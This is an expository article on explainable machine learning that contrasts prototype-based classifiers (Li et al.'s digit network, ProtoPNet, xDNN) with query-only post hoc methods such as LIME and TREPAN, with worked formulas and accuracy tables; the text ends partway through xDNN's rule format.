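# Prototype Models That Explain Themselves, and Explanation Methods That Only Query a Model's Outputs

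## Two ways to explain a model's decision

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to make the decisions of machine-learning models understandable to people. A machine-learning model is a program that gets most of its behaviour from data. Its designers choose a general form, and an algorithm adjusts the details until its outputs fit a set of examples. Such models read handwriting, score loan applications and help diagnose disease, often very accurately, but the people who build them frequently cannot tell why a particular input led to a particular output.

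One way to explain a model's decision is to build the explanation into the model, for instance by making it decide by comparing each input with stored typical examples. The other is to send inputs to a finished model and construct an explanation from its outputs, without examining its internals. Both ideas are older than current neural networks, and a very small model is enough to show how they differ.

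### A small classifier

The US Postal Service's collection of handwritten digits contains 7,291 images for training a model and 2,007 for testing it. Each image is a greyscale picture of 16 by 16 pixels, stored as 256 numbers, and has a label giving the digit the writer intended. A classifier for this collection is a function that takes 256 numbers and returns one of ten digits.

Suppose the classifier is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers from the layer below by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function. During training, an algorithm repeatedly feeds images through the network, measures how far the outputs are from the labels using a formula called the loss, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the loss. The trained model consists only of the arrangement of layers and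 the final weights.

*Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (La Rosa, 2024) points out that most deep networks split into two functions that run one after the other. The first, commonly called the backbone, turns the image into a new list of numbers, and the second turns that list into a digit. The latent space is the space of all lists the backbone could produce, like a map on which every image has a position. Training tends to move images with the same label closer together on this map, because that makes them easier for the second function to classify, so two sevens that share few dark pixels may still end up close to each other. But the map's coordinates have no names, so even someone who can read every weight and coordinate will usually learn very little about why the network classified an image as a seven.

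### Building the explanation in, or querying from outside

Some models are simple enough to serve as their own explanation. A short decision tree, which is a flowchart of yes-or-no tests on the input, is the usual example. *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning, calls this interpretability by design and counts prototype networks as a more specialised case of it. A prototype is a stored example, or a point in latent space that stands for examples, with which the model compares each new input. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of such models in medical imaging, write the whole computation in one line:

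$$\hat{y} = g(S(f(x), P))$$

Here *f* is the backbone, *P* is the set of prototypes, and *S* is the comparison, which gives each prototype a similarity score that is higher the closer the input is to that prototype in latent space. The last step, *g*, turns the scores into a class. A prototype that represents a piece of an input rather than the whole is called a prototypical part. For example, the image classifier ProtoPNet compares parts of a photographed bird with parts of birds in its training data.

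In this design, the last step uses only the similarity scores, so an explanation that lists the scores lists what the decision was based on. This is not true of models that add a second path around the prototypes. The backbone is also still an ordinary neural network. "This image is a seven because it lies close to that stored seven" explains the end of the computation, but not why the backbone placed the two images close together. Le and colleagues state that comparison with prototypes does not by itself make a model more interpretable than a plain linear classifier.

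A post hoc explanation comes from a separate procedure that runs after training and takes no part in the decision. Some of these procedures need white-box access to read the model's weights and internal activity. Model-agnostic methods need only query access, the ability to send inputs and read outputs. They all work in much the same way. They alter some data, collect the model's outputs for the altered data and summarise how the outputs change. With the digit classifier, one could blank out the horizontal stroke of a seven and see whether the output changes to a one. The summary may be a feature attribution, which gives each input feature a number for its share in the output, or a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the outputs. LIME, the best-known surrogate method, fits a surrogate around a single prediction.

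Methods that only query a model's outputs are flexible. An engineer can replace the model and keep the same kind of explanation, and an auditor can use them even if the company refuses to share the model's weights. However, the explanation is an estimate of how the model makes its decisions, and it has errors of its own.

### Prototypes without a teacher

Prototype models are in one sense self-learning, because their training images have only ordinary labels, such as "seven" or "two", with no notes on why an image is a seven or which stroke matters.

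*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) describes another approach, in which a model has an extra component, trained on human-written justifications, that writes a justification for each output. This component learns what human explanations sound like, but nothing ties its sentences to the computation that produced the output.

In a prototype network the loss does the work that a human explainer would otherwise do. Besides the usual penalty for wrong labels, it often contains a term like this one, which Le and colleagues give as a common form:

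$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{p \in P_{y_i}} \delta(f(x_i), p)$$

The term averages the latent-space distance δ from each of the *N* training images to the nearest prototype of the image's own class. Reducing it pushes every seven toward at least one of the prototypes for seven. The algorithm adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together. Many models add a projection step, which replaces each learned prototype with the nearest real training example or patch so that people can view it.

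This saves a lot of human labour, but the labels only indicate which images belong together, not why. If most of the sevens had passed through a scanner that left a smudge in one corner, a smudge would work well as a prototype for minimising the loss. This can be seen as a danger or as an advantage, since a prototype that shows a smudge at least lets somebody notice the problem.

### What a good explanation is supposed to do

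Whether either strategy works depends on what the explanation is for, and researchers use the same words for at least three different aims.

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish an explanation's plausibility, which is how convincing it is to people, from its faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process behind the output. To show that an explanation can be convincing without being faithful, they invent a system that highlights parts of a text to explain a classifier's decision. The system highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. People who use the system make better decisions because sensible-looking highlights go with correct outputs, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the classifier works. So neither users' approval nor their improved performance is evidence of faithfulness. La Rosa adds that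 users' satisfaction depends more on what they already believe than on how precisely an explanation captures the model.

A second aim is to predict the model's outputs. When the explanation is itself a small model, the test is easy: run both on the same inputs and count how often they agree. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, call this fidelity and separate it from accuracy, which compares outputs with the truth. A good imitation of a bad model has high fidelity and low accuracy. When the explanation is a piece of text, somebody has to read it and guess. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, gave that job to language models. A predictor saw another model's answer to a question, for example whether a patient has heart disease, and then guessed that model's answer about a patient who differed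 in one or two respects. It guessed once without the model's explanation of its first answer and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

$$\frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the score would be 0.09 divided by 0.30, or 30%. Scores ranged from 11% to 37% across 18 language models, so the explanations carried information about the models' behaviour. Depending on the model, between 5% and 15% of the explanations led every predictor to guess wrong.

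The most demanding aim is to describe the model's internal computation. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where the explanation and the model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the steps of the explanation match the steps inside the model. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) adopts this distinction and defines explanatory faithfulness as requiring that, at each layer, the explanation's intermediate values be close to the model's for inputs from a specified range of data. A match at every step brings matching outputs, but different steps can also produce the same outputs. For example, two programs that double a number give the same results even if one adds the number to itself and the other looks up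 the answer in a table.

Jacovi and Goldberg warn against assuming that models with built-in explanations pass this last test and post hoc methods fail it. Researchers had treated attention, which lets a network weight some parts of its input more than others, as a built-in explanation, until experiments cast doubt on whether the weights reflected what drove the output. A claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs the same checking as any other. Such checking is rare, at least in medicine. Of the 101 papers on prototype methods that Le and colleagues examined closely, 26 offered explicit explanations through parts or cases, and four of those 26 tested whether the explanations matched the model.

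Faithfulness is hard to measure partly because researchers have no agreed test for it. They rely on indirect tests, which rest on different assumptions and can give conflicting results across tasks and models, according to the thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). Jacovi and Goldberg also suggest asking how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs, rather than whether it is faithful. They argue that any explanation shorter than the model loses something, so some input will always expose a mismatch between the two.

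### Prototypes before neural networks

The oldest method related to the prototype model is the nearest-neighbour rule, which keeps all the training examples and gives a new input the label of the closest one. Statisticians were already analysing it in the 1960s. Case-based reasoning, a tradition in artificial intelligence, similarly handles a new problem by retrieving solved problems that resemble it. Studies of people inspired this approach. Experienced fire officers, for instance, often match a new situation to a typical one and do what usually works there.

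A nearest-neighbour rule with 7,291 stored digits is easy to follow in any single case, but it has too many examples for anyone to review as a whole. In *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, Bien and Tibshirani (2011) looked for a smaller set of examples, called prototypes. They drew a ball of fixed radius around each candidate image and sought a few prototypes whose balls covered as many images of the same digit, such as other sevens, and as few images of different digits as possible. Their algorithm adds up the number of uncovered images, the number of times a ball covers an image of a different digit, and a small penalty for each prototype. It repeatedly adds the image that lowers this total most. A new image takes the label of its nearest prototype.

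The resulting list kept seven of the 1,005 ones and 493 of the 1,194 zeros, because people write ones in much the same way and zeros in many. The first prototype, a one, covered 986 of the training images of ones. Used as a classifier, the selection made errors on 2.49% of test images, against 3.09% for the full nearest-neighbour rule, although Bien and Tibshirani picked the best point on a curve of test results, which makes that figure too optimistic. The version that classified best was too long for a person to read. It had 3,372 prototypes, nearly half the training set, and all but the first 458 covered no new image except themselves.

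These explanations are more complete than later ones because the prototypes are real images and people wrote the formula for the distance between two images. In this case, the formula ignores differences such as stroke thickness. When a backbone learns the distance instead, that part of the explanation is hidden in its weights.

*The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) describes a statistical model that needs no labels. It sorts data into clusters and picks for each cluster one real observation as its prototype, along with the few features that make it typical. From a set of recipes, it formed a chili cluster, chose "Generic Chili Recipe" as the prototype and selected beer, chili powder and tomato as the key features. Kim and colleagues then asked 24 people to assign recipes to clusters based only on the recipes' ingredients. Participants were right 85.9% of the time when each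 cluster was represented by the ingredients of its prototype recipe, and 71.3% of the time when it was represented by a list of top ingredients from a standard topic model. When asked, they showed no significant preference for either. Their preferences did not reflect the gain in accuracy, which is one more reason to distrust preference as a measure.

### Trees from closed networks

TREPAN, which Craven and Shavlik (1996) presented in *Extracting Tree-structured Representations of Trained Networks*, is an early example of the outside approach. It grows a decision tree that imitates a trained neural network. It first replaces the training data's true labels with the network's outputs. When a branch has too few real examples to choose a good test, TREPAN generates inputs that satisfy all the tests above that branch and queries the network for their labels, so it has enough data even deep in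 the tree. It extends the tree first where the most inputs arrive and the tree matches the network least closely.

Craven and Shavlik limited the trees to 15 internal tests and measured both accuracy and fidelity on data that the algorithm had not used:

| Task | Network's accuracy | Tree's accuracy | Tree's fidelity to the network's outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
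| Promoters (control regions in DNA) | 90.6% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding regions in DNA | 94.1% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Votes in the US Congress | 92.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On heart disease, a conventional tree grown directly from the data reached only 71.0%, so imitating the network produced a more accurate tree. The promoter row shows why fidelity should be reported separately from accuracy. The tree disagreed with the network on 14.3% of the examples but was wrong on only 12.4%, so it must have been right in some of the cases where they disagreed. This improves the tree as a classifier but makes it a worse explanation, because an explanation should also reproduce the network's mistakes.

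TREPAN does not require the network to have a particular structure or training method, and Craven and Shavlik remarked that it could also extract trees from other opaque systems, such as nearest-neighbour classifiers. It was therefore model-agnostic, though not called that. This generality also limits what TREPAN can explain. Fidelity of 94.1% means that the tree and the network gave the same output for about 94 patients in 100, but it does not show whether anything inside the network resembles the tests in the tree.

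## A bird classifier that compares parts with remembered parts

The comparisons in a prototype network are steps in the model's own computation, unlike the tests in TREPAN's trees. ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, is the best-known model of this kind for photographs. Researchers at Duke University and their collaborators built it to tell 200 species of birds apart. It grew out of a simpler network that compared whole images, which some of the same researchers had helped build.

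### Whole images and a decoder

Li, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, trained the earlier network on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. The network's backbone, called an encoder, compresses the 784 pixel values into 40 numbers. The network also stores 15 prototypes, each a list of 40 numbers, and computes the squared distance from the encoded image to each one. For each of the ten digits, the last layer multiplies the 15 distances by weights and adds the results. Softmax, a standard formula, then turns the ten sums into probabilities.

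Li and colleagues also added a decoder, a second network that turns a code of 40 numbers back into a picture. During training, the loss penalises any difference between an image and the picture the decoder rebuilds from its code. Feeding a prototype to the decoder produces a picture of that prototype.

This works only if the prototypes lie in a part of latent space where real images lie too. Two extra terms in the loss take care of that:

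$$R_1=\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\min_{i}\|p_j-f(x_i)\|^2 \qquad R_2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\min_{j}\|f(x_i)-p_j\|^2$$

Here *m* is the number of prototypes, *n* the number of training images and *f* the encoder. The first term pulls every prototype toward some training image, and the second pulls every training image toward some prototype. Li and colleagues tested the effect of removing each term on computer-generated pictures of cars, where the task was to name the viewing angle. Without the first term, the decoded prototypes stopped looking like real images. Removing the second made some prototypes nearly alike, and the set no longer represented all the data.

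The prototypes reduced accuracy only slightly. The network classified 99.22% of MNIST test images correctly, compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network. On the car images, it got 93.5% right, compared with 94.2% for the ordinary network.

The network's explanations are harder to interpret than they look, because its last layer weights distances rather than similarities. The prototype that looks like a zero has a weight of −25.66 for the class zero, so an image far from that prototype gets a much lower score for zero. The network therefore classifies largely by elimination. It labels an image of a six correctly because the image's distance from the other prototypes rules out the other digits. A prototype's picture can also be misleading without its weights. One prototype looks like a two but affects the scores for seven and eight more, with weights of −2.69 for two, −4.82 for seven and −4.14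 for eight.

The decoded pictures also lose detail. All the car prototypes came out in the same average colour, and prototypes trained on pictures of clothing lacked stripes, collars and texture. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the network had learned which features matter. That is reasonable for cars, since colour does not affect the viewing angle, but two species of sparrow may differ only in a few stripes on the head.

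Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *This Looks Like That* that the decoder failed to produce realistic pictures when they trained this kind of network on photographs of birds. Their own model, ProtoPNet, has no decoder. Each of its prototypes is the code of a patch in a training photograph, so a reader can look at the patch itself. The prototypes stand for parts rather than whole images. Because the model compares parts separately, it can match a head to a head even when two photographs of the same species differ in pose and background.

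### From a photograph to a score

The bird photographs come from CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 images with about 30 training images per species. Chen and colleagues enlarged the training set to about 1,200 images per species by rotating, skewing, distorting and flipping the originals. In most of their experiments, they also cropped each photograph to the bird, using the bounding boxes included in the collection.

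The classifier in the 2019 NeurIPS conference version of *This Looks Like That* takes a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels. Its backbone is a convolutional network, which slides small grids of weights across the image, so its output keeps the layout of the picture. Chen and colleagues used six existing backbones, already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs, and added two small layers to each. Each backbone and its added layers produce a 7 by 7 grid of latent patches. Each of the 49 patches holds 128, 256 or 512 numbers that represent the visual features around that place in the photograph.

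A prototype has the size of one cell. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each species, or 2,000 in all, and it computes the squared distance from every prototype to every patch. That makes 98,000 distances for a single photograph. It then converts each distance *d* into a similarity score *s*, using a formula that *Beyond $L_2$* (2026), a later analysis of prototype networks, restates:

$$s=\log\left(\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\epsilon}\right)$$

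The logarithm is the natural one, and ε is a small constant that keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. With ε set to 0.0001, the scores come out as follows:

| Squared distance | Similarity score |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.21 |
| 0.01 | 4.61 |
| 0.1 | 2.40 |
| 1 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 0.22 |

The score rises steeply close to the prototype and is nearly flat far away. Reducing the squared distance from 0.1 to 0.01 adds 2.2 points, while reducing it from 4 to 1 adds less than half a point, so one very close match can count for more than several loose ones.

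Each prototype now has 49 scores, one for each patch. Enlarging this grid of scores to the size of the photograph produces a heat map of where the prototype matched. ProtoPNet uses only each prototype's highest score to classify the bird, so a wing counts wherever it appears in the photograph, and a second patch that matches equally well adds nothing to the score.

The last layer multiplies the 2,000 remaining scores by weights and adds them up for each species *k*:

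$$\text{points}_k=\sum_{j=1}^{2000} w_{k,j}\;\max_{z}\, s(z,p_j)$$

The maximum runs over the 49 patches *z* of the photograph, and ProtoPNet predicts the species with the most points. The layer adds no constant, so the total for a species contains only weighted similarity scores. ProtoPNet also has no path that bypasses the prototypes.

The position of a patch is less exact than it looks on the heat map. One cell of the grid corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but the backbone calculates the cell's numbers from a larger area, called its receptive field. Chen and colleagues also trained a model on larger images of 336 by 336 pixels. One advantage, they write, is that the receptive field then covers a smaller share of the photograph, which makes it easier to see which part of the bird a prototype stands for.

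### Three stages of training

The labels name only the species, so the model has to learn on its own which parts of a bird are useful. Training has three stages.

In the first stage, gradient descent, the usual adjustment of weights to reduce the loss, changes the backbone and the prototypes together. The last layer stays fixed. Its weights are 1 between a prototype and its own species and −0.5 between a prototype and every other species. If a patch in a photograph of a sparrow lies close to a woodpecker prototype, the sparrow class loses points and the loss goes up. Two further terms, the cluster cost and the separation cost, shape the latent space directly:

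$$\text{Clst}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j\in P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z\in f(x_i)}\|z-p_j\|^2$$

$$\text{Sep}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{p_j\notin P_{y_i}}\ \min_{z\in f(x_i)}\|z-p_j\|^2$$

The cluster cost works as usual, pulling toward a prototype of the image's own class, but it applies only to the closest patch in each photograph. Patches showing branches or sky therefore need not be near that prototype. The separation cost is the same calculation for prototypes of the other species, with a minus sign in front, so reducing it pushes the nearest prototype of a wrong species away. In the 2018 version, the cluster cost had ten times the weight of the separation cost for images of 224 by 224 pixels.

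The separation cost, which was new, discourages prototypes that show something many species share, because such prototypes would lie close to photographs of the wrong species. It does not always succeed. Chen and colleagues show prototypes that consist of green background, which, like the scanner's smudge, is not part of the thing being classified. These prototypes help the classifier a little, because a bird in front of leaves is probably not a seabird, but they can also mislead it, because many species live in woods. *Diverse by Design* (2026), which proposes a later prototype model, shows an example from ProtoPNet with five background prototypes for a single species.

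The second stage is projection. Each prototype moves to the nearest latent patch from any training photograph of its own species:

$$p_j\leftarrow\arg\min_{z\in Z_j}\|z-p_j\|^2$$

Here *Z<sub>j</sub>* is the set of all those patches. Afterwards, the prototype equals the numbers that the backbone computes for one place in one real photograph.

Two prototypes can end up on the same patch, as happened with two for the common tern, each with a weight of 1.323. Chen and colleagues point out that one can treat them as a single prototype with a weight of 2.646. The model then has fewer distinct prototypes than its designers planned, but its scores don't change.

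The third stage fits the last layer while the backbone and the prototypes stay fixed:

$$\min_{w}\ \text{CrossEntropy}+\lambda\sum_{k}\sum_{p_j\notin P_k}|w_{k,j}|$$

Cross-entropy is the usual penalty for wrong labels. The second term pushes the weights between a prototype and the other species from −0.5 toward zero, and λ sets how strongly. This is meant to avoid reasoning by elimination, where a bird counts as a sparrow because no part of it resembles a woodpecker. Li and colleagues' digit network depended on that kind of reasoning. In ProtoPNet, most of the points for a species should come from parts that resemble that species. The optimisation problem is convex, so an algorithm cannot get stuck in a local minimum that is worse than the global one.

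Researchers now usually repeat the stages. The appendix to *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need* (2026) describes one such schedule. After the first projection, it repeats three steps until the model stops improving: fitting the last layer, training the other layers together, and projecting again.

### When projection leaves a prediction unchanged

Projection moves the prototypes after gradient descent has tuned them, so it could change the model's predictions. The 2019 version of *This Looks Like That* includes a theorem that gives conditions under which the predictions cannot change.

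The theorem concerns a photograph that the model classifies correctly before projection. It assumes that the patch nearest to each prototype is still the nearest one afterwards, that every species has the same number of prototypes, *m′*, and that the weights in the last layer are 1 for a prototype's own species and 0 for all others. It also limits how far each prototype may move, using a number δ between 0 and 1. If δ is 0.5, for example, a prototype of the correct species may move by at most 22% of its distance from the nearest patch in the photograph, and that distance may be at most 0.71. The limit for the other species' prototypes is slightly tighter. Under these conditions, the correct species can lose at most Δ points and any other species can gain at most Δ points, where

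$$\Delta=m'\log\big((1+\delta)(2-\delta)\big)$$

Small movements of the prototypes during projection cannot change a correct prediction if the top two species were at least 2Δ points apart beforehand.

However, the lead has to be very large. With ten prototypes per species, Δ lies between 6.9 and 8.1 whatever the value of δ, so the lead must be roughly 14 to 16 points. In one 2018 example, a Lincoln's sparrow gets 22.7 points for its own species and 14.9 for Henslow's sparrow, a lead of under 8. That model had twelve prototypes per species, which raises the required lead further. These totals were calculated after projection and the last layer's final fit, so the comparison is only rough. The theorem also limits a prototype's movement to a proportion of its distance from the patch, so the better the match, the less the prototype may move. It also assumes that the weights for other species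 are 0, while training holds them at −0.5 until after projection.

The theorem explains why projection does little harm when the cluster cost has brought training patches close to the prototypes. It does not guarantee this for a model trained in practice. Willard, Mokel and colleagues (2024), in *This Looks Better than That*, a later study by some of the same researchers, note that projection can reduce accuracy early in training and that the effect settles down over time. They therefore changed their rule for when to stop training so that it tracks accuracy both just before and after projection.

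### Two woodpeckers

The 2019 version works through a photograph that ProtoPNet classified as a red-bellied woodpecker. For each of two candidate species, it lists three prototypes with their similarity scores, their weights and the points that result:

| Candidate species | Similarity score | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-bellied woodpecker | 6.499 | 1.180 | 7.669 |
| | 4.392 | 1.127 | 4.950 |
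| | 3.890 | 1.108 | 4.310 |
| | | **Total from all prototypes** | **32.736** |
| Red-cockaded woodpecker | 2.452 | 1.046 | 2.565 |
| | 2.125 | 1.091 | 2.318 |
| | 1.945 | 1.069 | 2.079 |
| | | **Total from all prototypes** | **16.886** |

Each row appears beside a box on the new photograph, the training photograph that the prototype came from, and a heat map. The weights are all close to 1, so nearly all the difference between the species' total scores comes from the similarity scores. If ε is 0.0001, a score of 6.499 corresponds to a squared distance of about 0.0014 and a score of 2.452 to about 0.094. So the best match with a red-bellied woodpecker is about eight times closer in latent space than the best match with a red-cockaded one.

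The three rows for the red-bellied woodpecker add up to 16.929 points, about half of the total. The other 15.8 points come from prototypes that the example does not show. The three rows for the red-cockaded woodpecker cover about two fifths of its total. A full explanation would list at least ten rows for each species, and a reader who wanted to know why the model rejected the other 198 species would need about 2,000 rows. In practice, people see an excerpt, although every number in it is exact.

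The points don't measure certainty either. Softmax turns a lead of 15.85 points into odds of more than seven million to one in favour of the red-bellied woodpecker. Those odds are hard to believe when the model gets at least a fifth of its test photographs wrong. A NeurIPS reviewer of *This Looks Like That* (2019) asked whether the similarity scores relate meaningfully to the confidence of the prediction. The same reviewer and another asked what would happen with more or fewer than ten prototypes per species.

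The list of points is particularly useful when the model is wrong. In 2018 Chen and colleagues gave the example of a Wilson's warbler that their network had classified as a prothonotary warbler, by 18.698 points to 15.979. The rows show that the bird's wing matched prothonotary prototypes, and that its head scored higher against a stored prothonotary head than against the stored heads of its own species. A heat map without prototypes could have shown that the head mattered, but not which other head the network had matched it with. Chen and colleagues give this as the main advantage over attention models, which only mark the important regions of an image.

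### Accuracy then and since

The 2018 version of ProtoPNet used one backbone, VGG-16. It classified 74.5% of cropped photographs correctly, compared with 76.4% for an ordinary VGG-16 network. On full photographs, ProtoPNet got 71.4% right and the ordinary network 70.4%. The ordinary network's figures came from another group's paper, so the two models may have been trained differently. Chen and colleagues also tried the method on X-ray images of breast tumours, where it distinguished benign from malignant tumours with 82.6% accuracy. An ordinary network had reached 84.0% in earlier work.

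The 2019 version covers all six backbones on cropped photographs. ProtoPNet's accuracy was at most 3.5 percentage points below that of the ordinary network with the same backbone, and with some backbones it was higher. Chen and colleagues also combined several ProtoPNets by adding their points for each species. The combined models reached 84.8% accuracy on cropped photographs and 80.8% on full ones, on a par with some of the best networks of the time. The combined score is still a sum of points, so the explanation has the same form as before, but each additional network adds about 2,000 prototypes for a reader to inspect.

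Later work found that these results depend heavily on how one trains the model. Moffett, Willard and colleagues, in *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need (for Prototypical-Part Models)*, a 2026 paper, call such networks difficult to train because they react strongly to hyperparameters, the settings that a designer chooses before training starts. They replaced the squared distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths. (A NeurIPS referee had asked in 2019 why Chen and colleagues had chosen squared distance.) After the same kind of automatic tuning for both versions, the results on the bird collection were as follows:

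| Backbone | Accuracy with squared distance | Accuracy with cosine similarity | Prototypes (squared distance / cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-161 | 69.2% | 78.6% | 1,983 / 1,062 |
| ResNet-50 | 84.5% | 86.5% | 1,682 / 829 |
| VGG-19 | 69.2% | 73.4% | 2,134 / 809 |

Cosine similarity helped with every backbone and cut the number of prototypes by roughly half or more. But the choice of backbone mattered more. With squared distance, ResNet-50 scored 15 points higher than DenseNet-161, probably in part because this ResNet-50 had already been trained on iNaturalist, a large collection of photographs of animals and plants. Much of the model's skill therefore comes from the backbone, which the prototypes do not explain.

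The number of prototypes can fall much further. Willard and colleagues reached 86.2% accuracy on uncropped photographs with 253 prototypes, little more than one for each species. A person could realistically look through all 253, which few people would do with 2,000.

Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026), in *OPAL*, describe ProtoPNet and its variants as the dominant approach among image classifiers that are interpretable by design. They criticize the training as too complicated, with several stages and extra loss terms that need careful balancing for each new collection of images. In their model, the prototypes are fixed directions in latent space, and the backbone learns to match them in a single stage with only the usual penalty for wrong labels. This model was consistently more accurate than ordinary networks with the same backbones. On this evidence, using prototypes no longer has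 to reduce accuracy, at least when telling apart similar species or car models.

### What Chen and colleagues claim

Chen and colleagues write that ProtoPNet's explanations are "actually used during classification and are not created posthoc". This is true in the woodpecker example, where deleting the first prototype would lower the total for the red-bellied woodpecker by exactly 7.669 points. The explanation has explanatory faithfulness for the final steps of the computation, from the similarity scores to the species, because it consists of the same steps the model performs.

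The claim covers how the model uses the comparisons, but not why they produce the results they do, which remains hidden in the backbone. Li and colleagues had called their explanations "loyal to what the network actually computes", but added that the prototypes let a user only partially trace the path to a classification.

Chen and colleagues also claim, more loosely, that the network reasons in a way qualitatively similar to how ornithologists explain an identification. They support this with examples, such as a prototype whose nearest patches all show the white chest of a parakeet auklet, and they say they did not try to quantify how interpretable the network's units are. "This looks like that" means that two patches are close in latent space, and only tests with people can establish whether the patches also look alike to a person.

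## xDNN: prototypes found in one pass through the data

ProtoPNet needs many rounds of gradient descent because its backbone and prototypes change together. Angelov and Soares (2019), of Lancaster University, proposed a design that needs less computation in *Towards Explainable Deep Neural Networks (xDNN)*. Their classifier starts from a pretrained backbone, processes the training images one at a time and uses a fixed formula to decide which to keep as prototypes. Each prototype represents a whole image, as in Li and colleagues' digit network. Angelov and Soares (2020) published a revised version under the same title in the journal *Neural Networks*.

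### How an image becomes a prototype

The backbone is VGG-16, a convolutional network that Chen and colleagues also used. For each image, xDNN takes a list of 4,096 numbers from one of VGG-16's last layers and rescales each number to lie between 0 and 1. The rescaling uses the smallest and largest values at each position in the list across the training images, so xDNN has to go through the data once before the single pass that finds the prototypes.

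From then on, xDNN treats each class separately. It keeps two running averages for the class: μ, the mean of the lists so far, and Σ, the mean of their squared lengths. These are enough to compute the density of any point *x*:

$$D(x)=\frac{1}{1+\|x-\mu\|^2+\Sigma-\|\mu\|^2}$$

The difference Σ − ‖μ‖² is the variance, which measures how spread out the class is. At any moment it is the same for every point, so the points closest to the mean have the highest density.

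The first image of a class becomes its first prototype. For each later image, xDNN updates the two averages and computes the density of the new image and of every existing prototype. The image becomes a new prototype if its density is at least as high as the highest of theirs or at least as low as the lowest, so the designer doesn't have to set a threshold. In effect, a new prototype lies closer to the centre of its class than every earlier one, or further out than all of them. Any other image joins the cloud of the nearest prototype, which is the group of images that the prototype represents.

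The rule does not fit well with Angelov and Soares's description of the prototypes as local peaks of the density. A density measured from a single mean has only one peak, and half of the rule selects images where the density is lowest. Keeping these outliers still makes sense for a classifier, because they show how far the class extends.

### Six images, one number each

Suppose the backbone produced one number per image instead of 4,096, and six images of one class arrived with the values 2, 5, 6, 4, 9 and 7. Without the rescaling, which would make the numbers harder to follow, the rule works out like this:

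| Value | Mean so far | Density of the new image | Densities of existing prototypes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | | | First prototype |
| 5 | 3.5 | 0.182 | 0.182 | New prototype |
| 6 | 4.33 | 0.150 | 0.107 to 0.231 | Joins the prototype at 5, which moves to 5.5 |
| 4 | 4.25 | 0.308 | 0.121 to 0.211 | New prototype (highest density) |
| 9 | 5.2 | 0.048 | 0.060 to 0.155 | New prototype (lowest density) |
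| 7 | 5.5 | 0.122 | 0.055 to 0.169 | Joins the prototype at 5.5, which moves to 6 |

The second image of a class always becomes a prototype. With only one prototype to compare against, the highest and lowest densities are equal, so any new density is at least as high as the highest or at least as low as the lowest. The prototypes also depend on the order in which the images arrive. If the same six images arrive from smallest to largest, xDNN produces three prototypes, at 2, 5.5 and 9, rather than four.

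The moves to 5.5 and then to 6 assume that a prototype is the average of its cloud. The preprint gives a different formula, in which *S* is the number of images already in the cloud:

$$p\leftarrow\frac{S}{S+1}\,p+\frac{S}{S+1}\,x$$

The two weights add up to 1 only when *S* is 1. With two images in the cloud they add up to 4/3, and in a large cloud they approach 2. In the example, the last image would move the prototype from 5.5 to 8.33, although the cloud contains only 5, 6 and 7. The second weight should be 1/(*S* + 1), which gives 6. The accepted manuscript of the journal version repeats the faulty formula, and so does a follow-up paper, *Towards Deep Machine Reasoning* (Angelov and Soares, 2020). It is probably a misprint, since the formula for the class mean in the same papers has correct weights.

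Even with the corrected formula, the image xDNN shows a user may not match the list of numbers it uses for comparison. xDNN keeps the picture that started each cloud, while the list of numbers drifts toward the cloud's average. In the example, a user would see the image with the value 5, but the classifier would compare new images with 6. Angelov and Soares stress that their prototypes are actual images and not averages, but this is inconsistent with the formula. ProtoPNet avoids the mismatch by projecting each prototype onto a real patch.

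### From clouds to rules

After processing every class, xDNN puts all the prototypes into one latent space, where each point belongs to the nearest prototype. Neighbouring clouds with the same label then merge into what Angelov and Soares call MegaClouds. If a second class in the example has a single prototype at 13, the boundary between the classes lies at 11, halfway between 9 and 13, and the four clouds below it merge into one MegaCloud.

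To classify a new image, xDNN computes its similarity to each prototype:

$$S(x,p)=\frac{1}{1+\|x-p\|^2/\sigma^2}$$

xDNN finds the image's highest similarity to any prototype in each class, then picks the class with the greatest value. If σ is the same for all prototypes, as the notation in the journal version suggests, the image gets the label of its nearest prototype. An image with the value 10 would join the first class because its nearest prototype is at 9.

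Angelov and Soares write the result as a rule for each class, with a photograph in place of each *P*:

IF (image ~ *P*₁) OR (image ~ *P*₂) OR (image ~ *P*₃) THEN "daylight scene"

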